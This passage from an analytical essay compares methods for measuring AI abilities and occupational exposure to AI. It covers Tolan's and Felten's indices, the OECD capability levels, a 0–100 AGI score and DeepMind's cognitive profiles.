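Felten and colleagues had used the abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, whereas Tolan and colleagues broke occupations into tasks and judged which abilities each task requires. They used abilities to link benchmarks to work tasks because the two rarely match directly. Few jobs involve playing Go, for example, but planning matters in both Go and project management. Researchers can also work backwards from an occupation with low exposure to AI, identifying the abilities it needs and then the benchmarks that would have to attract more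 research before AI affected it.

To produce the 14 abilities, Tolan and colleagues merged several older lists, including the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the chapter headings of a book on animal cognition, and the areas of competence that Adams and colleagues listed for general intelligence. They kept two abilities separate if a person or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. They left out processing speed, which they did not regard as a proper ability.

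### Six annotators and two votes

For each of the 59 tasks, six annotators from a group of seven marked the abilities they thought absolutely necessary. The group had backgrounds in sociology, psychology, computer science and economics. The annotators worked separately, discussed the results, and then repeated the exercise. Average agreement, on a scale where 100 per cent is unanimity, rose from about 81 to 88 per cent.

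An ability counted as necessary if at least two of the six annotators had marked it. The final table therefore gives emotional self-control and quantitative or logical reasoning the same value for resolving conflicts, although all six thought the first was necessary and only two thought the second was. A separate group of AI researchers linked the benchmarks to abilities, again marking only those they thought absolutely necessary.

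Tolan and colleagues next estimated how much each occupation relies on each of the 14 abilities, based on its tasks and the time workers spend on them. The 14 shares for an occupation add up to 1, so an ability counts for less in a job that also needs many others. In their example, a surgeon and a person who screens offensive pictures online both rely heavily on vision, but the surgeon has to combine it with skilled hands, so progress in vision alone should affect the surgeon less.

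An occupation's exposure is then:

exposure = Σ w · a

Here w is the share of one ability in the occupation, a is the amount of AI research on that ability, and the sum covers all 14 abilities. Each occupation then gets a percentile rank from 0 to 1.

### Why they counted documents instead of scores

Tolan and colleagues measured research activity because they doubted that progress on different benchmarks was comparable. Metrics differ, and scores tend to jump at breakthroughs, so the straight trend lines that Felten and colleagues fitted to each benchmark could mislead. Tolan and colleagues also cite the 2018 paper on the full costs of AI for the point that scores may rise because of better hardware or more data.

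They searched AITopics, an archive of news, papers and blog posts about AI, and calculated the share of each year's documents that matched each benchmark. They acknowledged that this measures research effort, which may not produce results. Their calculation assumes that useful applications will soon appear in heavily researched areas.

To check the counts, they compared them with Google searches for the same benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.43. It rose to 0.68 when they left out the benchmarks for which Google recorded no interest, but those made up more than 80 per cent of the list.

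The counts themselves contain some odd results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Go | The board game | 17.3% |
| DRIVE | Finding blood vessels in images of the retina | 5.0% |
| ImageNet | Labelling photographs | 2.9% |
| RACE | Reading comprehension | 1.9% |
| SQuAD | Reading comprehension | 0.08% |

It is hard to believe that a specialised collection of retinal images attracted more attention than ImageNet, or that RACE attracted 26 times as much as SQuAD. The search probably also counted documents containing the ordinary words "go", "drive" and "race", which would make the abilities linked to these benchmarks look more heavily researched than they were.

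### Engineers at the top, street vendors at the bottom

By this count, AI research concentrated on vision, attention and search, comprehension, learning and abstraction, and quantitative reasoning. Almost none of it addressed social interaction or metacognition (knowing the limits of one's own abilities). Vision contributed little to most jobs' exposure to AI, because the annotators had linked few work tasks to it.

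The most exposed occupations were electrotechnology engineers, database and network professionals, and software developers. The least exposed were street vendors, people who clean vehicles and laundry by hand, and food preparation assistants. Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. The group considered this a change from earlier waves of automation, which had mostly affected jobs in the middle of the pay scale.

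The two rankings agree about cleaners and scientists, but not about pilots and dentists. Tolan and colleagues used broader groups of occupations, so the comparison is approximate:

| Occupation | Felten and colleagues | Tolan and colleagues, percentile of nearest group |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Most affected | 66th |
| Physicists | 2nd most affected | 91st |
| Surgeons | 3rd most affected | 71st |
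| General dentists | 6th most affected | 45th |
| Software developers | Not in the top ten | 98th |
| Housekeeping cleaners | 6th least affected | 3rd |
| Telemarketers | 2nd least affected | 15th |

The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.455. Tolan and colleagues also compared their scores with scores based on a checklist of how well tasks suit machine learning (correlation 0.31) and scores based on the wording of patents (0.37). They suspected that Felten's scores for drivers were much higher than theirs because the Electronic Frontier Foundation's data focused on perception. Their own list of work tasks didn't explicitly include navigation, which may have made drivers look less exposed than they are.

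They could not check their ranking against real changes in employment, because AI had not yet spread far enough through workplaces. They tested how much the ranking depended on the annotators by raising and lowering the number of votes for each ability by one standard deviation. Engineers stayed near the top and cleaners near the bottom. But train drivers, at the 72nd percentile, moved to the 97th with fewer votes and the 25th with more. Hotel and restaurant managers moved from the 12th to the 62nd percentile with more votes. The two ends of the ranking are therefore much more reliable than the middle.

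### Does a planning benchmark measure planning?

Both studies assume that progress on a benchmark is progress in the abilities that experts link to it. Tolan and colleagues argued that an AI system that plays board games or poker well must have abilities in memory, learning and planning, and that these abilities are useful at work.

As with IQ tests, what holds for people may not hold for machines. A Go program, for example, may be unable to plan anything except moves in Go. Tolan and colleagues noted that most of their benchmarks were specific, so a research team might find it easier or cheaper to build a specialised system for each one.

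The annotators' question doesn't remove this problem. They were asked whether a task inherently requires an ability in "a robot or a human", but they had long experience of how people do these tasks and very little of how machines do. More annotators would reduce individual errors but not a mistake that most of them share. *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021), a revision of Felten's method, replaced the PhD students' judgments with crowdsourced ones. This addressed the complaint that too few people had made the links, but left open whether people can judge which abilities a machine needs.

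A better test would be to check whether several AI systems that do well on benchmarks linked to planning also do well on unfamiliar planning problems. Neither study did this. The ADeLe Team later found mismatches between what benchmarks are meant to measure and what they do measure, which suggests that many links would fail this test.

A smaller weakness in the links between abilities and jobs is that surveys of work rarely mention abilities everyone has, such as moving around a cluttered room or following a simple order. Tolan and colleagues warned that their data may not fully represent these abilities. Cleaners use them all day, and some of them are still difficult for machines. A low AI exposure score for cleaners may be right, but the data can't show how much of the job depends on these abilities.

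### The OECD's five levels

Later schemes also sort AI by human abilities, but their main purpose is to describe AI systems. The OECD spent five years developing its AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them. The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking (including metacognition), learning and memory (including knowledge), vision, object handling, and robots.

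Each scale has five levels. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators*, level 1 means very limited or basic functionality and level 5 means full human capacity. The first ratings placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

The OECD argued that benchmark results mean little to people outside the field, and that even AI researchers can't tell how the results relate to work in real situations. It also acknowledged that there are often no adequate benchmarks for the higher levels, where AI would come close to human abilities. The ratings will therefore rely most on expert judgment at the levels with the highest stakes.

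The list of abilities is not entirely settled either. The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) describes ten indicators, the tenth being consciousness, while the main report has nine. The OECD calls this version a beta.

The indicators came out of the OECD's project on AI and the future of skills, which had earlier published Hernández-Orallo's chapter on the limits of human tests. They therefore derive fairly directly from the earlier work on abilities, though they use written descriptions instead of the calculations Hernández-Orallo preferred.

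### An AGI score from 0 to 100

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model and adapts tests for each. The co-authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose work on the model the paper cites, and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist whose machine-learning checklist Tolan and colleagues compared with their own scores.

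Each domain counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and 100 per cent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 just under 60 per cent. The scores were very uneven across domains, with strong results for knowledge and near-zero results for storing new long-term memories.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, called this a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objected to weighting the domains equally. A system that scores 90 per cent on processing speed and 0 on long-term memory storage gets 9 points for its speed, although it can't remember anything from one session to the next. A system that was perfect in the other nine domains but could store no new memories would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't learn a new job over several weeks.

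He also objected that the definition tests each system only once. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with building on a century of test construction and having a clear reference group, but finds it unclear whether performance after careful prompting should count. It adds that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model long predates its use in AI, but the tests and weights are recent choices that Hendrycks and colleagues need to disclose and defend.

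The ten domains cover only digital abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches them to a longer version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which has 16 broad abilities, including touch, smell and bodily movement. A system could therefore score 100 per cent without being able to move or handle objects. The paper also uses the scores in a model with only two dimensions, roughly reasoning and knowledge. This simplifies the mathematics but discards most of the detail the ten domains were meant to provide.

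### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy of ten faculties instead of a single total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (which include planning and resisting habitual responses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several faculties.

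They propose giving an AI system a wide range of tests for each faculty, with questions it can't have seen before. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions. A system that outscored 640 of 1,000 adults on memory would be at the 64th percentile for that faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, and a system below the median in any of them has a significant weakness.

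The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues reported no results because they considered existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

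Tolan and colleagues had found the same shortage in metacognition and social interaction five years earlier. But attention was among the most heavily researched abilities in their study and is among the least tested in the new one, because the two groups apply different standards. Tolan and colleagues counted any benchmark that requires a system to pick out relevant information, while Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate attention from other faculties.

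Testing whole systems with their tools makes scores harder to interpret. If a system can search the internet during a history test, its score reflects its searching as well as its memory. Burnell and colleagues suggest at least giving the people in the sample the same tools.

The proposal draws on several earlier ideas. It suggests using item response theory to combine test results and cites the 2019 article by Martínez-Plumed and others. It also cites Chollet and acknowledges feedback from Hernández-Orallo, but doesn't cite Brundage or Felten. Its 13 authors include Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on costs, and Shane Legg, who had tried with Hutter to define intelligence without using people as the standard.

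| Scheme | Abilities | Scale | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 9 | Levels 1 to 5 | Levels 2 and 3 in the first ratings |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 10 | One total, 0 to 100% | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 just under 60% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 10 | Percentile of adults, for each faculty | None yet |

A framework's results depend partly on which abilities it includes. Processing speed makes up a tenth of the AGI score, but Burnell and colleagues treat it separately because it depends partly on hardware. The OECD rates creativity, which Burnell and colleagues doubt anyone can measure objectively. Only the OECD has separate scales for robots, which matter for many of the jobs at the bottom of the two exposure rankings.

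### Back to jobs

None of the three schemes ranks occupations. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system unable to plan will struggle with long tasks, but acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty affects performance at work. They recommend testing a system on the actual job as well.

Economists have continued to use the older method. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, by Autor and several colleagues, used Felten's measure as one of three ways to identify tasks that AI could do, which is sensible given how weakly the measures correlate. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) still weights O*NET's 52 abilities by AI's estimated performance on each, although it also draws on reports from companies. It then lowers the scores of tasks that need physical or personal contact, which adds another judgment to the calculation. *Using profiles of cognitive capability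 to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) cites Tolan and colleagues and Felten, and compares what a task demands with what a system can do.

*Working with AI* (2025) instead uses people's conversations with AI systems, and signs of whether those conversations succeeded, to estimate which occupations AI can help. This avoids having to link benchmarks to abilities, but it can only detect uses that people have already tried. The paper also cites a review by Wang and others, which found that benchmarks of occupational tasks lean towards software development and don't represent the full range of work. In 2017, missing data gave computer programming a slope of 0, whereas an exposure score based on today's benchmarks could miss progress in almost every other kind of work.
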